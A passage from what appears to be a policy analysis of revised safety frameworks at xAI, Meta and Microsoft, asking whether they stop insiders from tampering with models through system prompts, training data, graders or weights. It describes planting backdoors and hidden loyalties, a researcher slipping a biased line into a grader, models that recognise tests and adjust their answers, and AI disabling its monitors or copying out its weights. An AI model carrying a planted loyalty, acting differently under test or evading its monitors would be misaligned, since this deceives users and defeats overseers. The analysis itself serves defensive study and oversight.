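xAI now says it "has implemented", rather than intends to implement, security standards that prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing its critical model information. It also adds protection against distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on the reasoning that Grok writes out before it answers. Distillation is a form of copying too, so the whole security section still concerns theft.

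The framework omits most of what xAI promised in May. xAI says it may publish reviews of how well it follows the framework, test results, figures on its internal use of AI and surveys of its staff, but it doesn't mention publishing prompts or reviewing changes to them. It keeps a looser version of the monitoring promise, saying that it watches Grok's public conversations on X and responds rapidly to risks, but not that a team is on duty at all hours. The framework appeared nine days after the deadline set by lawmakers who had asked about the new checks, and it contains no answer to them.

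xAI had not abandoned its promises. It keeps a public collection of Grok's prompts on GitHub, for example. But a commitment in the framework would carry more weight than a post on X, because xAI says it regularly reviews whether it follows the framework and protects employees who report that it doesn't. An employee who saw a colleague change a prompt without review could not report a breach of the framework, since the framework contains no such rule.

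xAI could reply that the document is about catastrophes. It concentrates on misuse that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over a billion dollars of damage, and an embarrassing chatbot does neither. That would be a reasonable limit if the prompt played no part in preventing catastrophes, but in August xAI added system prompts to its list of safeguards. They help enforce its "basic refusal policy", under which models decline requests that show clear criminal intent to cause severe harm. For attacks on critical infrastructure by hackers, xAI says it currently relies on that policy. It also uses a system prompt to tell its models not to deceive people.

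An employee who can edit the prompt alone can therefore weaken a protection against the harms that the framework covers. Training would still lead the model to refuse many requests, and xAI also lists filters, so one edit wouldn't necessarily remove every barrier. However, xAI trains its models to obey a hierarchy of instructions in which the system prompt outranks the user. This helps against users who try to talk Grok out of its rules, but the better the training works, the more reliably Grok will follow a tampered prompt.

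xAI's tests could also miss problems caused by a bot's instructions or code. xAI measures sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, and the July bot went wrong by mirroring users. But Lim says the underlying model was unaffected, so testing it without the bot's revived instructions could have produced a good score on the day the bot was praising Hitler. A test shows how a service behaves only if it includes the instructions and code that the service uses.

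The framework includes little about executives. Employees can report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies, a narrow form of the outside reporting route that RAND recommends. xAI doesn't say who decides on a release or who could refuse Musk. Ten House Democrats had raised that problem in July, after the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract for a version of Grok. Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025) reports their concern about his influence. They asked the defence secretary whether Musk could "unilaterally access, modify, or influence" it and what would prevent unauthorised changes, and the framework answers neither question.

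### AI Lab Watch's objections

The bluntest criticism came from *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on AI Lab Watch, a blog about AI companies' safety practices. The post first criticises the framework's treatment of loss of control. xAI's criterion for releasing a model is a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure. In one MASK example, the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

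AI Lab Watch objects that a 50% threshold is far too high and that the test measures the wrong thing. A model with secret goals could answer honestly about mammoths and behave well until it was trusted. So could a model with a planted loyalty like those in Lamerton and Roger, since a question about a zoo would not trigger that loyalty.

MASK is more useful against tampering with prompts, though xAI does not give that as its purpose. The test often uses a system prompt to push the model towards a particular conclusion, which is close to what happened in May. A model that refuses to lie under such pressure is a partial defence against an employee who orders it to, but a model with a dishonesty rate just under one half would be a poor defence.

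AI Lab Watch calls xAI's security claim about non-state thieves "not credible". It says xAI gives no justification for the claim, and could have let an auditor comment publicly or released the results of simulated attacks with the sensitive details removed. It also notes that reporters revealed, on the day of the claim, that xAI had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations. It adds that Musk said a week later that an engineer had taken the company's entire code repository.

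The leaked conversations are weak evidence, because they were users' data and nobody had to steal them. Musk's allegation is more serious if it is true. It concerns code rather than weights, and xAI doesn't define "critical model information", but it would be odd if the term excluded all the code behind its models. AI Lab Watch argues that outside groups can bribe or threaten employees, so a company that is very vulnerable to insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. That argument holds even for a company that cares only about theft, and it applies equally to tampering.

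AI Lab Watch wrote about a week after first publishing the critique that xAI had not replied.

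## December 2025 to 2026: revised frameworks at Meta, Microsoft and xAI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now call for published frameworks. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification as well as transfer. xAI (2025) says its December 2025 framework complies with SB 53, and Microsoft lists SB 53, the EU code and a New York law as the background to its 2026 update.

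Of the three companies that revised their frameworks in this period, only Meta added tampering to its security text. xAI named insiders for the first time in June 2026, and Microsoft left its security section almost as it was. The five questions get these answers:

| Question | Meta, April 2026 | Microsoft, February 2026 | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are insiders named? | Yes: "internal and external threat actors" | Yes, for high-risk models | No | Yes, in a list of threat actors |
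| Is modification named? | Yes: "tampering", "modification" | No | Only as attacks by users | Only as attacks by users |
| Is anything protected besides weights? | No | Unspecified "key assets" | "Critical model information" and reasoning traces, against copying | Reasoning traces, against copying; personal data and user content |
| Are changes by authorised staff controlled? | No | No | No | No |
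| Is there a check on the finished model or on executives? | Tests against a published description of intended behaviour; internal governance team and board | Internal audit, board oversight, anonymous reporting | Tests of honesty and flattery, anonymous reporting | Tests for deception and flattery, compliance reviews |

### Meta: "tampering" in place of "hacking"

Version 2 of Meta's framework is dated 7 April 2026. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published the next day, calls it "significantly updated and more rigorous". Meta had promised in version 1.1 to protect its critical and high-risk models against "hacking or exfiltration", and in version 2 it promises to prevent "tampering or exfiltration" of their weights. Unlike "hacking", "tampering" covers altering the weights however the person got access.

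Meta also promises baseline controls to protect the weights of the frontier models it releases against "exfiltration or tampering by internal and external threat actors". Version 1.1 did not mention insiders, but Meta now says they might tamper with a model. Cohere had named both insiders and modification without connecting them.

The baseline covers every frontier model that Meta releases, whatever its rating, even though security for models rated "moderate or lower" in Meta's table still depends only on how Meta plans to deploy them. Meta has also widened its definition of a frontier model, which used to include only models that exceeded the most advanced ones in existence. It now includes any new or substantially modified general-purpose model trained with at least 10^26 operations, and any that is likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in one of the framework's risk areas.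 A model that covertly favours a politician in WhatsApp is therefore more likely to be covered than it was in 2025.

Meta doesn't say what the baseline contains. The promise covers models that Meta releases, so it is also unclear whether the controls start with training or only shortly before release. If they start late, they could protect weights that someone has already altered.

Another improvement is that mitigations no longer lower the level of security. Under version 1.1, Meta tried to bring high-risk models down to moderate risk, a level at which it guaranteed no particular protection. Under version 2, Meta usually bases security measures on the risk threshold a model reaches when tested without mitigations. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta could not rule out that the model, without mitigations, reached the high threshold for chemical and biological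 risks and for cybersecurity. Meta then used mitigations to reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" and released the model in July. The clause on tampering should still apply to the model's weights.

Some of the text in version 1.1 was more specific. It limited access to "a small number of experts" for critical models and "a core research team" for high-risk ones. Version 2 replaces both limits with "heightened access controls". Neither version gives numbers like RAND's, but under version 1.1 an outsider could at least have questioned whether a group of, for example, 500 people was a core research team. To judge whether controls are "heightened", people outside Meta would need to know what the controls were before.

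Read literally, the table still gives high-risk models more protection than critical ones, and the gap has widened. Version 1.1 listed "security protections" at both levels, but version 2 lists them only for high-risk models and includes only access controls for critical ones.

Meta says that strictly reducing access to a critical model's weights is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because development requires more people to work with the model. This is a good argument for change control. A company can't lock away a model that a team is still training, so it has to check what the team does. Meta instead concludes that it will continue development only if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and it mentions no rule for approving or logging individual changes.

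Meta promises to justify each revision of the framework in a change log. The entry for April 2026 covers the new thresholds, risk areas, reports and responsible officers. Its only mention of security is that Meta's processes will match the threshold, and it omits the new word "tampering" and the reference to internal threat actors. The log therefore doesn't show whether the new wording reflects a change in Meta's security programme or only in how Meta describes it.

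### Where Meta's protection stops

All these promises concern weights. The engineer who adds biased conversations to the post-training data also changes the weights, but only indirectly, through a training run that her colleagues start for legitimate reasons. That could count as tampering with the weights, but the only specific remedy Meta names is control over access to them, and she doesn't need access. Of the six points where an insider could change a model, Meta's text clearly covers the checkpoints and partly covers late fine-tuning, since whoever does it has to write new weights. Meta describes no security for training data, training code, graders or system prompts.

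Meta's rule on later modifications could help a small change go unnoticed. When Meta makes a "non-material" change that increases a model's dangerous capabilities, such as a little fine-tuning, it presumes that the model stays at the same risk threshold and needs at least equivalent mitigations. This stops a team from avoiding safeguards by treating a slightly modified model as a new one. But Meta requires a new public report only for larger changes, such as a model trained from scratch, a substantial increase in computing power or a material gain in dangerous capabilities. The engineer's edit would meet none of these conditions, even though Lamerton and Roger found that a change that uses very little computing power can plant a backdoor.

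Meta's catastrophic scenarios don't include an insider who alters a model. The cyber, chemical and biological scenarios still concern misuse of a finished model. Meta also considers harm that a dangerous model might do before full release, for example if someone stole its weights or misused it inside the company, but doesn't mention changes to the model. When testing its safeguards for open models, Meta does consider adversaries who change a model's behaviour "through continued training", but they work on a downloaded copy or through a fine-tuning service, not inside Meta.

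In Meta's framework, sabotage appears only in the new section on loss of control, and the saboteur is the AI itself. In one scenario, an AI disables or corrupts the systems that monitor it, and in another it adapts its behaviour to evade them. Meta also plans to study whether an AI could copy its own weights out of the company. It defines loss of control as a situation in which humans can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, and cannot feasibly regain that ability. A secretly loyal model would not fit this definition well, because the person it serves could still direct it.

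One scenario does describe what successful tampering would look like from the outside, with a model's performance in tests that "consistently fails to predict deployment behavior". Meta looks for this by checking whether a model can recognise that it is being tested and adjust its answers. The engineer's model doesn't need that ability to behave well in tests, because nobody asks it about the right politician in the right situation. If it showed none of the abilities that Meta looks for, Meta would rate its loss-of-control risk as moderate or lower and require no specific mitigations.

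Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms fall outside its framework, for instance because they "unfold gradually", and says it handles them through other safety processes. A political slant in a popular assistant would cause harm gradually. Meta's other processes may well address such a slant, but the framework doesn't describe those processes.

### Measures that might reveal an altered model

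Three of Meta's other measures could expose tampering, although Meta introduces none of them for that purpose.

Meta keeps some of its tests secret from the teams that train its models, including tests of dangerous abilities, refusals, and propensities (what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do). It does this to stop models from overfitting, or learning to do well on particular tests without becoming safer. The secrecy also hinders a dishonest engineer who plants a behaviour in a model, because she can't check in advance whether the model will pass. It creates some separation between training and evaluation, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. But it helps only if the tests cover the planted behaviour, and MASK, the honesty test that Meta and xAI both use, would probably miss it.

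The model spec could be more useful. It publicly describes how Meta intends its frontier models to behave, including on honesty, refusals, following instructions and accepting shutdown. Meta promises to test its models against the spec and publish the results. Outsiders can use the spec to point out when a model departs from it. When Grok followed Musk's views on some questions, a clear spec would have helped settle whether xAI wanted this. A public spec would also make it harder for an executive to change a model's values, because he would have to edit the document or leave a visible gap between it and the model's behaviour.

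The tests still have to detect the gap, and a general test of adherence is unlikely to do better than Lamerton and Roger's auditors did. Meta's list of topics doesn't include political neutrality either, though the spec itself could cover it. The tests would be best at detecting broad changes, such as a training error that makes a model flatter everyone or a slant that affects most political answers.

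Meta's third measure is a whistleblowing protocol, which Meta says in version 2 that it is developing. Employees will be able to report breaches of the framework, as well as substantial dangers to public health or safety arising from catastrophic risks. They can report confidentially or anonymously, and will have protection from retaliation for reports made in good faith and regular updates on Meta's response. Version 1.1 had nothing comparable. An employee who noticed a strange batch of data could use the protocol if she considered the batch a breach. This might be hard to show, since the framework has no rule about changes to data, but she could argue that it was tampering.

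### Meta's two responsible officers

All reports under the protocol will ultimately go to Meta's internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer, and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, identifies the Chief AI Officer as Alexandr Wang. The framework does not name the director, who works under the Chief AI Officer.

The two officers have most of the important powers under Meta's framework. They assign each model's risk threshold, which determines how the model is secured. At the critical level, one or both of them oversee access to the weights. They also confirm revisions of the framework. The framework is inconsistent about who approves a release, since its account of the decision process allows either officer to approve a model, while its section on accountability requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment.

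On the first reading, one person can release a model alone. On the second, the director needs the approval of his superior, the Chief AI Officer, but has no stated power to stop a release that the Chief AI Officer wants. Neither reading requires approval from two independent people. The new version does improve on version 1.1 in one respect: outsiders now know whom to hold responsible, whereas version 1.1 left the decision to an unnamed "leadership team".

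If one of these officers wanted a model to favour him, he could tell a team to add training data that would make it do so and describe the change as a product decision. Meta does not define tampering, so a change made on his orders might not qualify. He could then approve the finished model. If a team member objected, her report would reach him. An anonymous report would conceal her name, but if only four people knew about the data, he could probably guess who sent it.

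Meta describes some checks from outside the AI organisation. New launches go through a mandatory risk review, the internal governance team periodically reviews how Meta manages risk, and the board of directors oversees compliance. The governance team would receive the objector's report at the same time as the officers, so the officers couldn't simply suppress it. But Meta doesn't say whether any of these bodies can overrule the Chief AI Officer on a frontier model, or whether they would examine the model's training data. A simple remedy would be to send any report about an officer only to people who don't answer to that officer. RAND's suggestion of an outside route would cover cases where the problem involves more senior people.

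Version 2 also puts less emphasis on openness as a check. In 2025 Meta wrote that it intended "to continue to openly release models". The corresponding passage in version 2 omits that sentence and mentions sharing weights only where this is consistent with the framework's processes. A closed model is easier to withdraw if someone has altered it, but outside researchers must rely more on Meta's own checks.

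### Microsoft: small changes around an old security section

Microsoft's framework of February 2026 is its first revision, one year after the original. A comparison of the passages relevant to insiders and altered models shows how little of the security text changed:

| Provision | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline security | "Robust", not described | The same |
| High-risk models | Protection from "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" | The same |
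| Access to weights | Core research, safety and security teams | The same |
| Simulated attacks | Attackers "seeking to steal the model weights" | The same |
| Critical models | "Tamper-resistant workstations", bandwidth limits | The same |
| RAND's work | Listed among standards | Also a "benchmark" for unreleased weights |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Used "as appropriate" | Not mentioned |
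| Detailed tests after the first round | At least every six months | After a material change in risk |
| Choice of outside testers | Not explained | Made by experts independent of the development team |

The unchanged rows have the same weaknesses as in the first version, and "tamper-resistant" still applies to an employee's computer. Microsoft's change log lists no changes to security.

Microsoft now says it uses RAND's security levels as a benchmark for protecting unreleased weights and "critical infrastructure", but it doesn't say which level it aims for. The reference might eventually matter, depending on the level, because RAND asks for a second approver for sensitive code only from SL3 upwards. Even SL3 would leave the engineer's dataset largely unprotected.

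In 2025 Microsoft repeated its detailed tests at least every six months, whether or not anyone reported a change to the model. It now repeats them when there are "material changes to the deployed model's risk profile", such as significant fine-tuning. This saves work and makes sense for honest changes, but it is less welcome as a safeguard against insiders. It relies on someone recognising a change as material, and an insider will not report their own tampering. The loss is limited, because the tests measure dangerous abilities rather than detect tampering, and Microsoft still runs its quicker screening every six months.

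Microsoft has also removed its example of monitoring a model's chain of thought, a method that could have revealed a hidden preference after release. Microsoft may still use this monitoring, but it no longer tells the public about it. The change log's entry for "other edits" might cover the deletion.

Under a new rule, Microsoft screens a model after substantial fine-tuning, which it defines as using more than a third of the computing power that went into the base model. If Microsoft doesn't know how much computing power went into another company's base model, it sets the limit at a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. An insider would need far less to tamper with a model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so one pass over 100 million tokens with a trillion-parameter model takes about 6 × 10^20 operations, less than 1/5,000 of the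 limit. Lamerton and Roger's 60,000 conversations would reach 100 million tokens only if they averaged more than 1,600 tokens each.

The limit is reasonable for its purpose of flagging when fine-tuning might have made a model much more capable. It is not suited to detecting tampering, which would require Microsoft to log and review small runs as well as large ones.

Microsoft's new risk categories are harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines harmful manipulation as a model's ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale", which might cover a model that secretly promoted a politician to millions of users. If Microsoft could rate such a model as high risk, its protections against insiders would apply for a reason connected to tampering. But Microsoft hasn't set risk levels for either category, so for now neither can trigger stronger security. It says it is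 still researching how to test for them.

Even with risk levels, Microsoft would measure how well a model can manipulate people, not whether someone has made it do so. The engineer's model might be no more persuasive than the previous version. Microsoft also forbids customers to use its AI services to misinform or manipulate people, but that rule would not restrain an employee who changed the model.

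Microsoft's governance has improved slightly. Experts independent of the development team now decide whether to bring in qualified outside testers, so a team that wants to hide something can't make that decision itself. Microsoft now runs its screening after post-training as well as before it, though the screening measures general skills such as mathematics and software engineering. Employees, who previously had "the ability" to report concerns, are now "encouraged" to do so, and an annual course on business conduct reminds them. As in 2025, the same executives approve models, and the same auditors and board oversee the process.

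### xAI in December 2025: a new name and the same thief

On 30 December 2025, xAI replaced its Risk Management Framework with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. xAI repeated its August claim that its security was sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. xAI lists encryption of weights, role-based access, and real-time monitoring "to prevent unauthorized transfer". These measures mainly guard against copying, and xAI doesn't mention insiders in its security section.

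xAI's framework again lists system prompts as a safeguard. Even after the Grok incidents, it doesn't specify who may edit a prompt, whether a second person has to approve the edit, or whether xAI keeps a record. It still omits the company's May 2025 promise to review prompt changes.

xAI does say that "risk owners", staff responsible for particular risks, carry out periodic audits to enforce the framework, but it gives them no rule on prompt changes to enforce.

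xAI ends the same document with a description of its training data, which a different California law requires. The data comes from the public internet, other companies, users, contractors and xAI's own staff, and xAI says it "cleans, processes or modifies" datasets. For reinforcement learning, it uses human feedback, automatic checks of answers, and grading by other models. The data and the graders are two of the points where an insider could change a model.

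None of this appears in the section on security. xAI wrote the disclosure to explain where its data comes from, so it had no particular reason to discuss protecting that data there. But xAI plainly knows that people inside and outside the company add to and alter the data, and the framework has no rule for approving their additions and changes.

### xAI in June 2026: insiders on the list

xAI's next version (xAI, 2026) took effect on 30 June 2026 and draws on the EU Code for its terms and its method of identifying risks. It adds a Security Goal, an internal document that lists the attackers xAI's security should stop. The list includes "insider threats" for the first time, along with sophisticated non-state actors, state-sponsored actors and others that xAI can foresee. xAI promises to review the goal at least once a year.

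xAI names insiders here but does not say what it expects them to do. The measures that follow are the same as in December, namely encryption, role-based access and monitoring for unauthorised transfer. All three are suited to preventing theft by insiders, but role-based access still admits staff whose job is to alter a training run and who could therefore tamper with it.

xAI has also dropped its claim that its security is sufficient against a motivated non-state thief, the claim that AI Lab Watch had called "not credible". It now says that its standards are "appropriate" and refers to two outside schemes, NIST 800-171 and SOC 2. The new wording is easier to defend, but it also promises less. xAI names more kinds of attacker than before and no longer says that it can stop any of them.

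The word "integrity" also appears in the security section, where xAI promises to protect the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability of personal data and user content". This promise concerns information about users and what they write, not training integrity. If a user's conversations later became training data, the promise might cover them while xAI stored them, but it would not cover code, graders, weights or sample conversations written by staff. In the same paragraph, xAI promises to give people only the access they need and to review that access regularly, which would not hinder the engineer.

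xAI still lists system prompts among its safeguards and still describes no change control for them. It says it may run new tests after the release of an updated model, a serious incident, a new use or integration that materially increases risk, or some other sign that its earlier assessment no longer holds. It doesn't list edits to a prompt. A change to the surrounding code, such as the one that revived Grok's old instructions in July 2025, could count as a new use or integration that increases risk, but only if someone noticed the risk beforehand.

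In its incident response steps, xAI also assumes that the danger comes from users. It may revoke the accounts of users involved, shut a system down until it has a better solution, and review the incident afterwards. It doesn't mention suspending an employee's access or correcting a prompt, which is how it ended the Grok episodes. Its general promise to "mitigate and contain" incidents could cover both, but listing them would give staff a procedure to follow in an emergency.

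Two of the research methods in the new version could help xAI find tampering. The framework lists "reviews of training data" as a source of general information about risks, along with web searches and interviews with experts. It also mentions model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a particular flaw so they can study it, such as Lamerton and Roger's models with planted loyalties. xAI could train a similar model, give it to its own testers without warning, and see whether they found the loyalty. The framework presents both methods as ways to estimate risks from a model's abilities and tendencies, and neither requires xAI to check who changed what.

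Harmful manipulation is now one of xAI's four main risk areas, and Microsoft also tracks it as a capability. xAI describes the risk as a highly manipulative model "potentially being misused" to cause large-scale harm. Misuse usually means something a user does, but an employee who made Grok promote a political view to everyone on X could cause the same harm without any user doing anything wrong. The framework would be stronger if xAI said that it covers this case.

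In December, xAI said employees could report breaches anonymously with protection from retaliation, and could report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. The June version of its framework lists "employee escalation" as one way for xAI to learn about incidents but doesn't repeat either assurance, though employees may still have these rights under the law or internal policy. The June version also no longer names xAI's tests or gives the pass marks published in December, including the 50% limit on dishonesty.

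xAI promises to develop and release a model only if its risks are "acceptable", but doesn't say who makes that judgement or who could overrule that person. It mentions legal and compliance reviews of whether staff follow the framework. Neither new version answers the House Democrats' question about whether Musk could modify Grok on his own.

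## What the cited security standards require for changes to models

Microsoft and xAI could object that the five questions treat them unfairly. Their security sections are short, but both cite general security standards with detailed rules on who may change a system and how. If those rules already cover changes to models, a framework doesn't need to repeat them.

Microsoft cites SP 800-53, SP 800-218 and SOC 2, and xAI cites SP 800-171 Revision 3 and SOC 2 Type II. The "SP" documents are Special Publications of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls. SP 800-171 is a shorter set of requirements, drawn from that catalogue, for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. SP 800-218 covers secure software development. SOC 2 is an audit of a company's controls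 by an independent accountant.

The objection is partly right, because these standards include change control, which would restrain an insider if a company applied it to training. But under the standards, each company largely decides where to apply it, and neither Microsoft nor xAI has said what it decided.

### Approving a change and approving a person

*Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) lists the requirements of SP 800-171 and the SP 800-53 control each is based on. Three of these requirements bear directly on insider tampering.

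Configuration change control requires a company to define which types of change it will control. The company must then review each proposed change of those types, approve or reject it after explicitly considering its effect on security, document it, and monitor what follows. Neither Microsoft's framework nor xAI's is this specific about changes.

Under access restrictions for change, only qualified and authorised people may start a change. A company might also allow changes only at certain times.

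Ross and Pillitteri describe the third requirement, separation of duties, as a response to the "abuse of authorized privileges", so it is aimed at insiders. In their examples, different people handle programming, configuration management and quality assurance, and whoever administers access doesn't also administer the audit logs. A related requirement protects those logs from modification and deletion, because a person under audit might otherwise alter them.

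The access restrictions wouldn't stop the engineer who edits post-training data, since she is authorised to make changes. Change control might, because it also requires approval for each change. If her company listed edits to training data among its controlled changes, someone would have to review her edits before anyone trained a model on them.

These controls might still not stop her. The change-control requirement doesn't specify that someone else must review the change. Separation of duties would require a second person only if the company had decided to separate preparing data from approving it. The reviewer must consider security, but friendly remarks about a politician have no obvious effect on security in the usual sense.

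Her edit also may not count as a change to the system. SP 800-171 defines a system component as an information technology asset, which may include hardware, software and firmware. Training code easily fits that definition, but a file of sample conversations fits it less well. A company could still choose to treat the file as a controlled item.

### A standard for keeping secrets

Ross and Pillitteri wrote NIST SP 800-171 to protect the confidentiality of government information. They started from the moderate baseline of SP 800-53, a standard set of controls for systems that need a medium level of protection. They removed controls that were mainly the government's responsibility, that other controls already covered, or that were "not directly related to protecting the confidentiality" of the information.

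They also point out that confidentiality and integrity depend on many of the same mechanisms, and that the requirements therefore protect information from unauthorised modification as well as disclosure. This is a fair point. An attacker who can't log in can neither read a file nor alter it. But their list of removed controls shows where the overlap ends:

| Control | SP 800-53, moderate baseline | SP 800-171 |
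|---|---|---|
| Review and approval of changes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on who may make changes | Yes | Yes |
| Separation of duties | Yes | Yes |
| Protection of audit logs | Yes | Yes |
| Separate control on testing and validating changes | Yes | Removed |
| Keeping earlier configurations | Yes | Removed |
| Integrity checks on software and information | Yes | Removed |
| Change control by the system's developer | Yes | Removed |
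| Independent assessors | Yes | Removed |

Several of the removed controls are the ones most important to training integrity. Comparing a model in service with its approved fingerprint is one kind of integrity check. Developer change control applies during development, which is when the engineer makes her edit. Keeping earlier configurations lets a company go back to a clean version. xAI may do all of these things anyway, but outsiders can't infer that from its citation of SP 800-171.

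Microsoft's citation is better in this respect, because SP 800-53 includes everything in the table. But SP 800-53 is a catalogue of controls that organisations choose from, and Microsoft doesn't name a baseline or any individual control.

The scope of SP 800-171 is also limited to components that handle the protected government information or that provide security for those components. A company can isolate these components in one part of its network and leave everything else outside the standard.

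Weights and sample conversations aren't normally government information, so the reach of xAI's citation depends on what information xAI applies the standard to. If xAI treats its weights as the protected information, the standard covers the machines that train its models and the code and settings on them. If xAI applies the standard only to data from government customers, its training systems could be entirely out of scope. xAI mentions encrypting weights immediately after citing the standard, which makes the first reading more likely, but its wording fits both.

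Even where the standard applies, it leaves some values unspecified, such as how often to review staff privileges. Federal agencies can set these values for their contractors, but if they don't, the company chooses its own.

### What a SOC 2 auditor looks at

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria for SOC 2. Its change-management criterion, CC8.1, concerns how a company authorises, tests, approves and implements changes to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures. Because it explicitly includes data, it fits the engineer's case better than the NIST requirement does, at least as written.

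A Type I report covers the design of the controls at one point in time. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. xAI's reference to Type II therefore means that an outsider looked for evidence that people had followed the rules, for instance by picking a sample of changes and checking who approved each one. Such a check could reveal that staff routinely skip reviews. Microsoft lists SOC 2 as a source of good practice and doesn't mention an audit result in that passage.

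However, the audited company describes the system that the auditor will examine and designs its own controls to meet the criteria. A SOC 2 audit usually covers a service that customers buy, because customers are the main readers of the report. A company could truthfully say it had passed an audit in which the auditor sampled fifty software updates to a chatbot service, found an approval for every one, and never saw a training set.

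xAI says only that SOC 2 Type II evaluations "supported" its security standards. It doesn't give the systems or the period that they covered, or say whether they included processing integrity, an optional SOC 2 category on whether a system processes data completely, accurately and with authorisation. Companies generally share the full reports with customers in confidence, so a business that buys Grok may be able to find out more than the public can.

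### NIST's additions for AI models

NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) adapts SP 800-218 to AI. It deals with training directly and marks which tasks are new.

SP 800-218 is a weaker defence against tampering with models than SP 800-218A. Under SP 800-218, companies store code so that only authorised people and tools can access it, and they decide whether people, automated tools or both will check it. A company could follow this without having a second person read every change to its code. SP 800-218A adds the tasks of protecting training data and weights from unauthorised modification, and the whole practice of checking data before use.

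SP 800-218A has something to offer at most of the six points where an insider could change a model:

| Point of change | Main recommendations in SP 800-218A |
|---|---|
| Training data | Monitor its integrity, look for poisoning and tampering before use, record where it came from |
| Training code | Restrict access, review or scan it, monitor activity in training pipelines |
| Graders | Keep reward models in secure storage, apart from the main models and data |
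| Checkpoints | Use fingerprints, digital signatures and approval by several people, in proportion to risk |
| Late fine-tuning | Monitor changes to stored models, retest after retraining or new data sources |
| System prompt | No specific measure, and operation after release is out of scope |

Checking data before use is the measure most likely to catch the engineer, because it doesn't depend on whether the person who supplied the data had permission. The tasks that protect data from "unauthorized" modification are weaker against her because her access is authorised. Booth and colleagues give the check high priority and suggest methods such as anomaly detection and filtering, with human review as an option to consider.

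Records of where each part of a model came from (its provenance) would help after an incident. Booth and colleagues recommend that companies track the origin of all training data where they know it, and list the data whose origin they don't know. They add that keeping old training data can help investigators find the cause of a fault.

The retesting rule in SP 800-218A is also stricter than Microsoft's framework, which calls for detailed tests only after a material change in risk. Under the SP 800-218A rule, a new data source calls for a retest however small the training run, though the retest would reveal a problem only if it tested for that problem.

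SP 800-218A is voluntary and describes itself as a starting point from which companies may omit what doesn't suit them. It covers development but not operation, so it would not have addressed the edits to Grok's live prompt in February and May 2025.

Neither Microsoft nor xAI mentions SP 800-218A in its security section. Microsoft cites the general document, SP 800-218, and its engineers may well use the AI version too, but a promise to follow the general document doesn't cover the AI version's additions. Microsoft could bring recommendations on training data, reward models and provenance into its framework by citing SP 800-218A.

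### Where software controls fit training badly

Even if a company applied all of these controls to training in good faith, some would work less well than they do for ordinary software.

Booth and colleagues observe that AI blurs the boundary between code and data. In an ordinary program, the code largely determines the behaviour, and a colleague who reads a fifty-line change can usually tell roughly what it will do. The code that defines a model's architecture can be reviewed the same way. But the weights exist only after training, and Booth and colleagues accept that companies can't yet track everything that goes into them. They advise companies to document which parts their secure practices don't cover. Such a list would be useful in a framework, but neither company's security section includes one.

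Size is one difficulty. At one minute per conversation, a person working full time would need about eight years to read a million conversations. Sampling doesn't help much when the bad examples are rare. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned examples were enough for a simple backdoor. If 250 of the million conversations are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 22% chance of containing any of them.

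The problem is sometimes smaller than this. If the company keeps a version history of its data, the reviewer can read only what the engineer added, as software reviewers do with code, and 250 conversations would take about four hours. This doesn't help when the whole dataset is new, for example when a team has used a model to generate a new set of conversations. Then the reviewer needs to examine the program and instructions that produced the data, and check that the file came from them.

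Reviewers also learn less from reading training data than from reading code. One conversation in which an assistant speaks warmly of a politician may be proper, but its effect depends on the thousands of other examples around it and becomes visible only after training. A reviewer who approves every item individually could still approve a pattern that she would have rejected if she had seen it as a whole.

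Reward signals raise a different problem, because researchers change them constantly as part of their work. For example, a team might get approval for an experiment on making answers more helpful. Over two weeks, a researcher runs forty versions, adjusting how much weight the grader gives to tone, accuracy and length. In one version, he also adds a line to the grading model's instructions that favours a certain company's products. He was authorised to alter the grader for this experiment. If that version scores best, the team may build the next release on it.

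Secure storage for reward models doesn't prevent this, since he isn't breaking into anything. A company also couldn't sensibly require a formal review of all forty versions, most of which it will throw away. The reviews would slow research badly, and reviewers with so many requests would probably start approving them unread.

The review would work better at the point when an experiment becomes part of a product. Before a checkpoint moves toward release, someone outside the team could compare its data, code and grader settings with the last approved versions and ask for a reason for each difference. This would replace forty reviews with one, and the line added to the grader's instructions would be among the differences. It would only work if the records were complete and the researcher couldn't edit them. The company would also have to apply the same rule to data written by experimental models,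 or a planted preference could get into the release through their answers.

The existing standards allow this arrangement. Under SP 800-171, a company chooses which types of change to control, so it could control the promotion of models to release and leave early experiments uncontrolled. But it could also classify all of training as research and control none of it.

### Whether a citation is enough

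Companies have good reasons to cite a standard instead of writing new rules. Many organisations have used these controls for years, and auditors know how to test them. NIST publishes a companion to SP 800-171 with procedures for assessing each requirement. A company that invented its own scheme might overlook something as basic as protecting its logs. Citing a standard also avoids giving attackers details of a company's defences.

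Microsoft runs the infrastructure on which it trains and deploys its models, and it describes safeguards at the infrastructure, model and system levels. The controls it already applies to its cloud services may therefore cover the training machines without extra work.

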